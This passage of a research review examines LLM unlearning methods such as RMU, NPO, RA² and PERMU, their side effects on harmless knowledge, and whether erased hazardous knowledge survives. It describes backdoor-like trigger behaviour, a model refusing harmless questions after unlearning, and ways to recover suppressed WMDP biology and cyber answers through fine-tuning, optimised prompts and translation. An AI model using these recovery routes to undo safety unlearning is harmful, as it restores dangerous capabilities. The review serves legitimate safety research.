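Dang and colleagues explain the losses by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a certain trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong response. In unlearning, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, its words to the triggers, and the displaced representation to the wrong response. The model learns to move its representation to the target when such words appear. Unlike in an attack, nobody intends this result, and the model gains no harmful ability.

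If an anatomy question listed "SARS-CoV-2" as option C, the retrained early layers would detect the word and displace the vectors at that position and after it. The answer is computed from the vector at the prompt's last token, which comes after the options, so the displacement would reach that vector and the answer would go wrong. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) independently describes RMU in much the same way, as highly sensitive to keywords and almost like a switch that distorts the representations of all later tokens once it detects a hazardous concept.

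The account needs an extra step for preference-based methods, which set no target for the representations. Dang and colleagues show that adding small random noise with variance $\mu$ to a representation raises the expected loss on the text by about

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, provided that the loss curves upward around that point. Random displacement therefore raises the loss on forget-set text, which is also what preference-based methods do, and Dang and colleagues treat the two as effectively equivalent. But two procedures can raise the same loss by quite different routes. Their better evidence is a measurement at layer 8, which became much less sensitive to added noise on forget-set text after both kinds of unlearning.

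They then derive how a trigger word affects the output. Let $z$ be the representation of an ordinary question in the unlearned model, and $z+\epsilon$ the representation of the same question with a forget-set word in it. They assume that $\epsilon$ is small and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance $\eta$ in every direction. By the same linear approximation as in their earlier analysis of RMU, the output changes by $\Delta = J^\top\epsilon$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to $z$. This change is also normally distributed:

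$$\Delta\sim\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;\eta\,J^\top J\bigr).$$

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, the output is the right option's lead over the best wrong one, and $J=(3,4)$. Then $J^\top J=25$. With $\eta=0.01$, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a model that normally answers a question with a lead of 1 gets it wrong about 2% of the time. With $\eta=0.04$, the standard deviation is 1 and the model gets the same question wrong 16% of the time.

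The algebra is simple and correct, so the theorem holds if its assumption does. To check the assumption, Dang and colleagues recorded how the representations at layer 7 changed when they swapped an option, and plotted the changes along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a roughly normal cloud centred near zero. This is only modest support, because two directions out of 4,096 can't establish that the variance is the same in all of them. Zephyr also processes text from left to right, so the representations of tokens before the swapped option do not change. If the plot includes those tokens, they would pull the cloud's centre toward zero.

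The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the backdoor account. RMU trains the model to move the vectors of forget-set tokens a long way toward one fixed vector. If a keyword triggers that movement, the change is neither small nor zero on average. Perhaps the keyword's vector moves far and disturbs later tokens less strongly through the attention layers. The plot doesn't separate the change at the keyword from the changes at later tokens.

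One prediction that did hold up is that a longer target vector, which should make the disturbance larger, also makes the model less robust. With RMU at layer 7, accuracy on the swapped questions fell as the target's length $c$ increased, and with Adaptive RMU it fell as the multiplier $\beta$ increased. Developers who strengthen the displacement to erase more thoroughly, or to make RMU work at a deeper layer, therefore reduce retain-robustness. Some of the decline in accuracy may be general damage, because large values of $c$ also lower accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions.

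Dang and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by how closely they matched the meaning of the forget-set document they came from, and found that the closest matches did the most harm. With RMU, longer phrases did more harm than shorter ones. Accuracy fell from 52.7% with two words to 48.3% with four, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen, which is consistent with each additional forget-set word adding to the disturbance.

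### Adding noise to the retain set

If the retain loss acts as a defence against the backdoor, strengthening it might restore retain-robustness. Dang and colleagues propose random noise augmentation (RNA). At each training step, it adds a small random vector to the frozen model's representation of a retain-set text, at one layer. The model in training then has to match this noisy version instead of the exact original. The change needs no extra passes through the network and works with all nine methods. They measure the benefit as the share of lost accuracy that comes back:

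$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{with noise}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

| Zephyr-7B | MMLU with the swapped option | Reported recovery | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 → 52.3 | 34.2% | 28.2 → 29.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3 → 56.6 | 81.7% | 28.6 → 30.0 |
| RSV | 48.8 → 56.4 | 83.2% | 28.4 → 29.6 |
| NPO + KL | 29.4 → 48.0 | 60.9% | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| NPO + MSE | 43.2 → 46.3 | 18.5% | 26.2 → 28.8 |
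| DPO + KL | 40.8 → 47.1 | 32.9% | 27.1 → 28.2 |
| DPO + MSE | 24.9 → 56.0 | 91.4% | 25.9 → 29.2 |
| SimNPO + KL | 33.3 → 41.9 | 32.3% | 26.8 → 27.6 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 31.2 → 52.5 | 74.2% | 27.1 → 28.7 |

Recovery averages 66.3% for the representation methods and 51.7% for the preference-based ones. Ordinary MMLU accuracy barely changes, and WMDP accuracy rises by up to 3.3 points, so the model forgets slightly less. Accuracy on related subjects can improve greatly. After RMU, Llama-3-8B scored 60.3% on MMLU but only 34.7% on the benchmark's college biology questions. With noise, the biology score rose to 60.4%.

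More noise helps only up to a point. Accuracy on the swapped questions first rises with the noise scale $\nu$ and then declines, and the preference-based methods tolerate less noise than the others. Dang and colleagues relate this to a second theorem, which estimates the probability that the noise cancels or reverses the harm done by a trigger word:

$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g_{\text{per}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right].$$

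Here $g$ and $g_{\text{per}}$ are the gradients of the loss without and with the trigger word. If the gradients are equally long and $\nu=\eta$, the formula gives 35%, and quadrupling the noise gives 42%. It can never exceed 50%. They describe the protection as holding "with high probability", but the theorem promises at best a coin toss. (Their own variances lead to $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ where the formula has $1+r$, with $r$ the ratio of the two gradient lengths. This lowers the probabilities a little further and leaves the limit of 50% in place.)

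The theorem also assumes that the finished model's representations are noisy, although the method adds noise only to the training targets. For the representation methods, which use a squared-error retain loss, noise with mean zero largely averages out:

$$\mathbb E\lVert h-(h_0+\delta)\rVert^2=\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so training still pushes toward $h_0$ on average, and the noise only makes individual updates more variable. This variability can lead training to solutions that are less sensitive to small changes, so the measured benefit may well be real, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

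The noise did little damage elsewhere, usually changing scores by less than a point on eight tests of truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and reading. The largest drop was 2.6 points, on the truthfulness test with NPO and KL. Weight decay and dropout, two older ways of preventing overfitting, were less reliable than the noise, although weight decay beat it for SimNPO with KL, by 45.4% to 41.9%.

Other results suggest that the noise helps in fewer cases than the averages imply. RMU gained nothing from it when the planted option was a phrase of two to sixteen words. Dang and colleagues also picked the best noise scale for each method from a range of values, so a developer who can't test every value should expect a smaller benefit. And the noise can't repair badly tuned unlearning. In one run on BBC news articles, RMU had reduced the model's score to 18.0 on knowledge it was meant to keep and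 13.7 on knowledge it was meant to forget. Adding noise raised these scores to 51.0 and 53.9, which mostly undid the unlearning.

### An ordinary question after a hazardous one

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a complete WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. They repeated the test with the swapped option.

| | MMLU | With the swapped option | After a WMDP question |
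|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU with LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| RMU | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| RMU with LAT | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| RA² | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

The preceding question brings Zephyr's accuracy close to chance after RMU. It hardly affects the original models, so prompt length doesn't explain the drop. Of the three edited Zephyr models, RMU with LAT has the best MMLU score but the worst score on both mixed tests. Thaker and colleagues had also found LAT to be worse than plain RMU, so this result probably isn't specific to one training run. LAT probably does worse because it trains the model to displace forget-set representations even after an adversary has perturbed them, which widens the region of activation space that leads to the target.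 Harmless questions close to the forgotten subject may then fall inside that region. On Qwen3-8B, however, LAT made no such difference.

In one example, Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green. The model trained with RMU and the one trained with RMU and LAT both answered "chlorophyll". When the researchers put an introduction mentioning biosecurity before the same question, both models produced strings of meaningless letters.

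Ling and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in where the displaced representations end up, since RMU's random target is unlike anything that ordinary text produces. Their method, Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²), sends each forget-set token toward representations of ordinary text instead. It keeps a collection of 5,000 retain-set vectors, called anchors, and spreads them out so that they cover the space well. For each forget-set token with representation $h$, it finds the three nearest anchors $r_j$ and minimises

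$$\sum_j \alpha_j\bigl(1-\cos(h,r_j)\bigr),$$

where closer anchors get larger weights $\alpha_j$. A second loss, one layer higher, holds retain-set representations in place, as in RMU.

Reversing the sign of the attraction, so that tokens moved away from the anchors, produced just as much forgetting but lowered accuracy after a WMDP question from 43.0% to 24.0%. Since everything else in the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the direction of the displacement matters. The remedy is only partial, because Zephyr still loses a quarter of its accuracy after a hazardous question and Qwen3-8B almost a third.

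### Fluency, refusal and invented answers

Multiple-choice tests also miss damage to free text. Hu and colleagues asked models unlearned on WMDP data about astronomy, mathematics, sociology and other college subjects, and used the original model to measure the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity was 1.4 for the original model's own answers, 2.4 after SCRUB, 101 after NPO and 108 after gradient ascent, so much of the text from the last two must have been close to nonsense. Yet MMLU accuracy after gradient ascent on the same data was still 57.8%, so the model could choose the right letter even when it could no longer write a proper answer. With other forget sets, such as the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent raised perplexity only slightly.

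Hu and colleagues also combined each ordinary question with one about the forgotten subject. The overlap between the model's answer and the original answer to the ordinary question fell by half or more in almost every case. They do not report the same score for the original model, which may also answer the second of two questions less fully, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unlearning.

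The same kind of pairing reveals excessive refusal. Thaker and colleagues asked models about two of TOFU's invented authors at once, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so it left the question about the retained author unanswered, though it had answered that question when asked it alone. The pairing affected gradient ascent much less, although its answers were worse to begin with.

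A model that had never seen the forgotten author answered the second question correctly and made up an answer to the first. A perfectly unlearned model might therefore also invent an answer, if the standard is a model retrained without the data. Hu and colleagues point out that matching the retrained model can mean accepting invented answers, while a fixed "I don't know" reveals that information was removed.

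There is little sign that unlearning makes models less truthful in general. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Dang and colleagues used the multiple-choice version and measured 38.5% for the original Zephyr and between 34.2% and 43.3% after the nine methods. Ling and colleagues scored written answers instead, and RMU left the result almost unchanged, at 34.5 compared with 34.8 before unlearning. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored zero while keeping 50.8% on MMLU. Its answers to other questions were badly garbled, so the zero probably reflects unreadable text more than false answers.

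Unlearning can also make a model less confident. The earlier study by Dang and colleagues found that RMU lowered confidence on hazardous questions, as intended, but confidence in correct, harmless answers falls too. Ling and colleagues report that, on questions with the swapped option, the average log-probability of the full correct answer fell from −3.5 in the original Zephyr to −8.3 after RMU, making a typical correct answer about 120 times less probable. After a WMDP question, it fell from −11.0 to −95.4 for RMU with LAT, while RA² left it at −11.0. These experiments don't measure calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that becomes both less confident and less accurate could remain well calibrated.

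### Choosing what to train on

Some of the damage comes from the training text, because the forget set may contain facts that the model never knew. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that these facts can still produce large gradients, which disturb the weights while removing hardly any knowledge. With gradient ascent on cross-entropy, the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token. This factor is close to 1 for facts the model doesn't know, so the updates are largest where there is least to forget. Checking what the model knows before unlearning should avoid this damage.

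Only some tokens in a forget-set sentence carry the unwanted information. In "Pell was born in Valparaíso", the model needs "was born in" for every other biography. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each token by the lowest combined loss that training could reach if it had to suppress that token and preserve performance on the retain set. A low score suggests that the token is specific to the forget set, while a high score means that suppressing it would damage something else the model has learned. Computing the scores exactly would take a separate optimisation for every token, so the method learns which tokens to select during training.

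*What Should LLMs Forget* proposes training more often on the retain examples closest to the forget set, because unlearning damages performance on them most. However, retain texts that are too close can bring the unlearned material back. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that the forget and retain sets have to mark the boundary between what to forget and what to keep in fine detail. Forgetting should cover every way of asking about the target facts, but it often spreads to related concepts and to questions that have the same form. The paper reports that methods that had seemed to fail began to work once the training data marked this boundary finely enough.

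### How LAT changes the encoding of refusal

Training against perturbations can also change how a model represents a behaviour that developers want to strengthen. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the released model with its ordinary safety training, one further trained against perturbed token embeddings, and one further trained with LAT at layer 4. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they computed the difference between the model's activations on the two instructions. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

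| Llama-2-7B-chat | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

LAT concentrated refusal in two directions, whereas Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread it over more. Most of the change is in the second direction, whose share roughly quadrupled, so refusal did not collapse into a single direction. The result comes from one model and a small set of instructions, and the differences within each pair of instructions reflect their topics as well as whether the model would refuse.

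If most of a behaviour depends on two known directions, developers can protect it from later edits more easily than if it depends on twenty. But features overlap in superposition, so an edit could accidentally disturb those two directions and affect most of the behaviour at once. Benchmarks of general knowledge would not show the change.

### Side effects and remedies

The table lists the measured side effects for Zephyr-7B unless it names another model.

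| Side effect | Method | Size | Known remedy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when a forget-set word appears | Representation methods | 19–30% of original accuracy lost | Noise on retain-set representations; 66% recovery on average | Dang and colleagues |
| The same | Preference-based methods | 28–58% lost | The same; 52% recovery on average | Dang and colleagues |
| Wrong answers after a hazardous question | RMU; RMU with LAT | Accuracy 29.5% and 24.5%, originally 55.9% | Attraction to retain-set representations; 42.2% | Ling and colleagues |
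| Loss of a neighbouring subject | RMU on Llama-3-8B | 34.7% in college biology, with MMLU at 60.3% | Noise on retain-set representations; 60.4% | Dang and colleagues |
| Garbled free text | Gradient ascent; NPO | Perplexity 108 and 101, originally 1.4 | A fluency term, as in ELM; untested in this setting | Hu and colleagues |
| Refusal of harmless questions | Preference training on TOFU (Llama-2-7B) | One refusal for a pair of questions | None tested | Thaker and colleagues |
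| Low confidence in right answers after a hazardous question | RMU with LAT | Log-probability −95.4, originally −11.0 | Attraction to retain-set representations; −11.0 | Ling and colleagues |
| Refusal concentrated in fewer directions | LAT on Llama-2-7B-chat | Two directions hold 74% of the variation, originally 54% | None tested | Abbas and colleagues |

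## Whether the information is removed or only made unreachable

An edit can damage a model's other knowledge and still leave the information it was meant to erase in the weights. Most of the evidence that the information remains comes from experiments in which researchers take an edited model that no longer gives the right answers, make a small change to the model or the prompt, and see whether the answers come back. If they do, researchers usually conclude that the edit only suppressed the information.

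### The argument from recovery

The argument has three premises:

1. After the edit, the model no longer answers questions about the target correctly.
2. A small change brings the correct answers back.
3. The change was too small to teach the model those answers.

If all three are true, the answers must have been in the weights all along. Experiments can establish the first two directly, so the argument depends on the last. The word "small" is misleading there, because what matters is whether the change contained the answer, whatever its size. For example, a single sentence can teach a model that Nora Pell, the invented novelist, was born in Valparaíso, so naming the city after one training step on that sentence doesn't show whether the weights already held the fact. But if the model names the city after a month of training on cookery books, the weights almost certainly held it before.

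Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information between the edited weights and the answer. If the edited weights and the added material together carry no information about an answer, no procedure that uses only them can beat guessing. Accuracy above chance therefore means that the information came from the weights or the material, and the experimenter has to rule out the material to show that the weights still held it.

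### What survives in a model after RMU

Arditi (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released after using RMU to make it unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. On hazardous prompts, its activations from layer 8 on differed sharply from the original model's and had much larger norms. Arditi argues that RMU mostly works by filling the residual stream with meaningless content that later layers can't process.

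Clearing that content made the model's answers coherent again, though they still differed from the original model's. It also recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on the WMDP biology questions and about 45% of that lost on the cybersecurity questions. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published, this would put the model at about 54% in biology, compared with 64% before RMU, and at 35% in cybersecurity, compared with 44%. The intervention didn't train the model on any text, so it's hard to see how it could have taught the model biology.

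The rest of the lost accuracy did not return, which Arditi attributes to a deeper kind of unlearning. RMU retrains the weights that determine what MLP neurons write to the stream, but not the weights that determine when they fire. Neurons that used to contribute knowledge about hazardous subjects may now write the meaningless content instead, so removing that content would not restore what they used to contribute. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

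Doshi and Stickland used the same released Zephyr model, and their results suggest that the deeper part was not removal of information either. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "best changed prompt" is the rewording, translation or set of worked examples that raised accuracy most.

| WMDP subject and model | Original | After RMU | Best changed prompt | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
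| Biology, Zephyr-7B | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | 42.0 | 10.6 | 24.1 | 41.1 |
| Biology, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 46.8 |

Training on general web text restored almost all the accuracy, including the part that Arditi could not recover, so most of the answers must have survived in the weights. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning had added a filter that stops the models from answering.

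The changed prompts are much weaker evidence about RMU. Scores after RMU were below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no valid answer, which counted as wrong. Changing the prompt raised accuracy roughly to the level of guessing, as would happen if the models had merely started giving valid answers. The study's tenfold increases came from LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. On Llama, for instance, translating the biology questions into Hindi raised accuracy after LLMU from 3.0% to 37.4%.

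One of the researchers behind RMU replied to Arditi that their paper was mainly about models that customers can fine-tune only through the developer's servers. The developer can reapply the edit after each fine-tuning, so suppression may be enough in that setting, but it isn't enough once the weights are public. The researcher also questioned whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and suggested calling it "circuit breaking", a name from later work that extended the method to other harms.

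### Training on related but harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, designed their experiments to satisfy the third premise. They distinguish relearning, in which further training revives what a model already knew, from learning the content from scratch. They retrain on texts that are related to the test questions but do not contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make a model forget ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then retrained it on questions and answers from which they had removed every mention of one book by each author, and tested whether it could name the missing books. It named them more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

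In a test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, versions of Zephyr answered 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.9. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.3, and retraining on general paragraphs based on public articles then raised it to 6.2. After NPO, retraining raised the score from 1.3 to 5.0.

These grades are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure an answer's relevance to the question, and a fluent wrong answer can still be relevant. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original Zephyr, but the original partly declined at least one of these questions, so retraining may have made the model more willing to answer as well as more knowledgeable.

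The Harry Potter result is much harder to explain as retraining teaching the model the text again. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then retrained it on general facts about the characters. They gave it the first half of each of 15 passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the book, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 0.78 after retraining. When they used NPO for the unlearning instead, retraining raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72. General facts about the characters don't contain the book's wording, so the wording must have come from the weights.

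A small experiment with lists of first names suggests how this happens. Most unlearning losses lower the probability of each token in a forget-set text given the tokens before it, but don't target the link between one token and the next. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it produced "Mark" again, although the retraining text didn't contain that name. The model produced the pair in every test when the original lists had seven repetitions of it, in 97% of tests with five, in 23% with three, and in none with one. The last result serves as a control, because a model that was guessing common names should sometimes have guessed "Mark" there too.

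After RMU, retraining easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subject, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about that subject well.

### The reply: some tests teach

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual inference that if information can be recovered after unlearning, it was only suppressed. They argue that some tests put new information into the model, and that others give different results depending on the form of the question. They think current tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is.

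Their clearest experiment used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known its invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors, trained the model on some and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Facts about one invented person should not help with another, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess some answers. The same training would also have raised the accuracy of a model that had truly forgotten the authors, and researchers would have reported that the unlearning had failed.

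They make a similar case against optimised prompts. In an earlier study, a string of 100 tokens placed before each question raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

Specifying the answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying 55% of some 1,300 answers takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. The string could therefore have contained the answers. The requirement is even lower than this estimate, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.

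But a string that has room for the answers does not necessarily contain them. The researchers in that study optimised the string on fewer than ten examples, and there is no obvious way for the answers to other questions to have got into it. To test whether a string can supply knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them. They then optimised a string on that model using seven of the questions and gave the string to the original model, which had not been trained to memorise them. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as proof that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may instead have made the model better at choosing among options. Testing a string optimised on the original model would help to distinguish these explanations. Under either explanation, accuracy rose by 14 points in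 a model that had not undergone unlearning, so a similar rise after unlearning is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

The results also depend on the form of the question. With the optimised string, an RMU model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions, but only 26.3% of its written answers were correct. Retraining likewise restored the model's ability to choose the right letter but not its preference for the right answer's text, especially after NPO. In another test, based on finding the shortest prompt that produces a given answer, NPO appeared to reduce knowledge when the model had to choose a letter but increase it when the model had to write the answer.

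This dependence on format weakens claims that information is absent more than claims that it is present. If a model picks the right letters far more often than chance, and nothing in the test could have taught it, it has information about the answers even if it can't write them out. But failure in one format shows little about how the model would do in others. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers test several formats, report how much information a test could add (an "injection budget"), and account for patterns shared between training and test questions.

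They do not claim that unlearning works. They cite a finding that retraining an RMU model on five retain-set texts raised its biology accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, and they accept this as a sign of weak unlearning. Their criticism applies most strongly to tests that use optimised prompts or questions of the same type as the retraining data. It barely applies to the web-text result, because a model doesn't learn the answers to a multiple-choice test, or the habits of taking one, from ordinary web pages.

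### Controls that separate teaching from recovering

Deeb and Roger had already built a test for this problem. They collect independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model forget all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning removed the facts, relearning the year of one event should not help the model recall the year of another. But if unlearning only taught the model to withhold such facts in general, retraining can undo this, and the model also recalls the facts it wasn't retrained on.

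They also retrain the original model in the same way, because retraining may improve test-taking in general. Their recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, both after retraining. For facts from pretraining, this rate was at least 88% for three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. Weakening or dropping the retain loss often made little difference, so the need to preserve other knowledge does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

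The ratio is somewhat flattering to recovery, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. A stricter measure subtracts what a model that never learned the facts would score:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{never learned}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never learned}}},$$

with all three accuracies measured after the same retraining. If the original model reaches 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means 61.6% for the edited one. With 25% for a model that never learned the facts, the share recovered is $36.6/45$, or 81%. That is lower than 88% but still most of the knowledge.

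Deeb and Roger measured how much retraining itself teaches a model, using one dataset of invented names with random birth years. They retrained a model that had never seen these names. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, so the retraining taught it almost nothing. The result probably differs from TOFU's because random years leave no pattern to learn.

They also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining.

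The test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. When the model had learned the birthdays in a separate round of fine-tuning, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for two of the methods but remained high for RMU. If the original model could give nearly all the birthdays, 35% is hardly better than the score of a model that never learned them. The methods may therefore be able to remove facts that a model learned late, and experiments on such facts, including those with TOFU, can make a method look better than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

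Failure to recover the facts would not prove that they were removed either. A method might hide each fact in a different way, so making one accessible again would not expose the others. The test also requires facts that don't help a model learn each other. Deeb and Roger note that it would be hard to build for a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

The best comparison is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues call this retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models, but the experiments with filtered data and natively unlearnable models showed that it is feasible at smaller scales.

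### Answers that reappear in the middle layers

Researchers can also look for the information inside the edited model without retraining it. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, translated the vectors at each layer into next-token predictions and tracked the rank of the correct answer's first token. After gradient ascent, the token rose quickly in the middle layers and stayed high in the last layers, so in these examples the edit had not even fully suppressed the answer.

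This kind of evidence avoids the risk that the test itself teaches the model the fact, because the test adds nothing to the model. But a plausible answer can rank high through general knowledge, so the rank is most informative when compared with the rank in a model that never learned the fact.

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, UGBench, to test whether 13 unlearning methods block different ways of reaching the same fact. A model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also fail when a question uses another name for Charles, asks who Prince William's father is, or asks for the son's birthday. Most methods did poorly at preventing correct answers to such questions.

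Wang and colleagues' own method, PERMU, creates the training target by first adding random noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject. Without a recognisable subject, the model relies on grammar and context, and its predictions resemble those of a model that hasn't learned the fact. PERMU subtracts a multiple $C$ of the ordinary predictions from these noisy ones, and trains the model to match the result. Suppose "Valparaíso" normally scores 8 and a vague word scores 3, while under noise they score 2 and 5. With $C=0.5$, the new scores are $2-4=-2$ and $5-1.5=3.5$, so the vague word now scores much higher. The noise is not strictly adversarial, because no search selects its direction. They chose where to add it by measuring how sensitive the model is to changes in each token, and found that changes to subjects' names affect it about twice as much as changes to other words,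 or more.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent and adjusted for length, after Llama-2-7B had unlearned 5% of TOFU.

| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

With PERMU, the probability is half that of the older methods but still about two and a half times that of a model never trained on the authors. The comparison also favours PERMU somewhat, because Wang and colleagues tuned the other methods to preserve general performance, and several then produced very little forgetting. In the version published in 2026, Wang and colleagues extend the evaluation to 15 methods, more datasets including WMDP, and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and find similar gains.

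PERMU addresses the middle layers only indirectly. Its loss compares final predictions, so a model could achieve a low loss by cancelling the answer in the last few layers. Lower probabilities on reworded questions therefore show that the answer is suppressed more broadly, but only re-examining the middle layers or running a retraining test could show whether the information was removed.

The usual output scores can miss an answer that is still in the model's output. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that gradient ascent had reduced to repeating single words. Its scores suggested successful forgetting, but when asked which language an invented author writes in, it still produced the key word, "English".

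### Erasing the signature of a person

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to weaken a model's representation of a person directly. Their method, ERUF, takes the average activation on prompts about the person, subtracts the average on other prompts, and treats the difference as the person's signature. While the model runs, a small added module shrinks the part of the activation that lies along the signature, but only when that part is unusually large. They then fine-tune low-rank adapters to reproduce the effect, so the module is no longer needed.

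Two measures are meant to distinguish suppression from a weaker representation. One is how often the model's output names the person. The other, EL10, is the probability after unlearning of words associated with the person in the first ten tokens of the answer, divided by the same probability before unlearning. An EL10 of 0.05 means these words are twenty times less likely than before.

| Model after ERUF | Outputs that name the person | EL10 |
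|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3B | 0.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.0 |

Llama 3B never outputs the person's name, so it would score best of the four on an ordinary test. But words associated with the person are three times as likely as before, and Mahmood and colleagues classify the result as obfuscation. Although they describe EL10 as an internal measure, it is calculated from output token probabilities and is better understood as a more sensitive output test. Part of the training also directly lowers the probability of the person's name, which EL10 sometimes counts.

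Indirect questions about the person, such as those using an alias or a description, give stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered the person's identity 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% after ERUF. After four other methods, recovery ranged from 54.4% to 74.6%, and three of the four increased it. ERUF also shifted hidden states 5.9 times as much on prompts about the person as on harmless ones, but it could suppress information about other musicians along with the one it targeted.

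Mahmood and colleagues claim only that the representation is weaker, and they allow that intensive fine-tuning might recover more of it. A difference of averages is also a linear signature, and earlier experiments on gender showed how much information non-linear probes can still recover after an edit has equalised the averages.

### Newer methods under retraining

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report one of the more recent retraining tests. BLADE does not perturb representations. It trains the model to become uncertain about each token of the forget set, using the loss

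$$\frac1N\sum_{t}\max\bigl(0,\;0.7\log V-H(p_t)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $V$ the size of the vocabulary, and $H(p_t)$ the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when every token is equally likely. A token stops contributing once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. Between forgetting steps, the method repairs any damage to the retain set.

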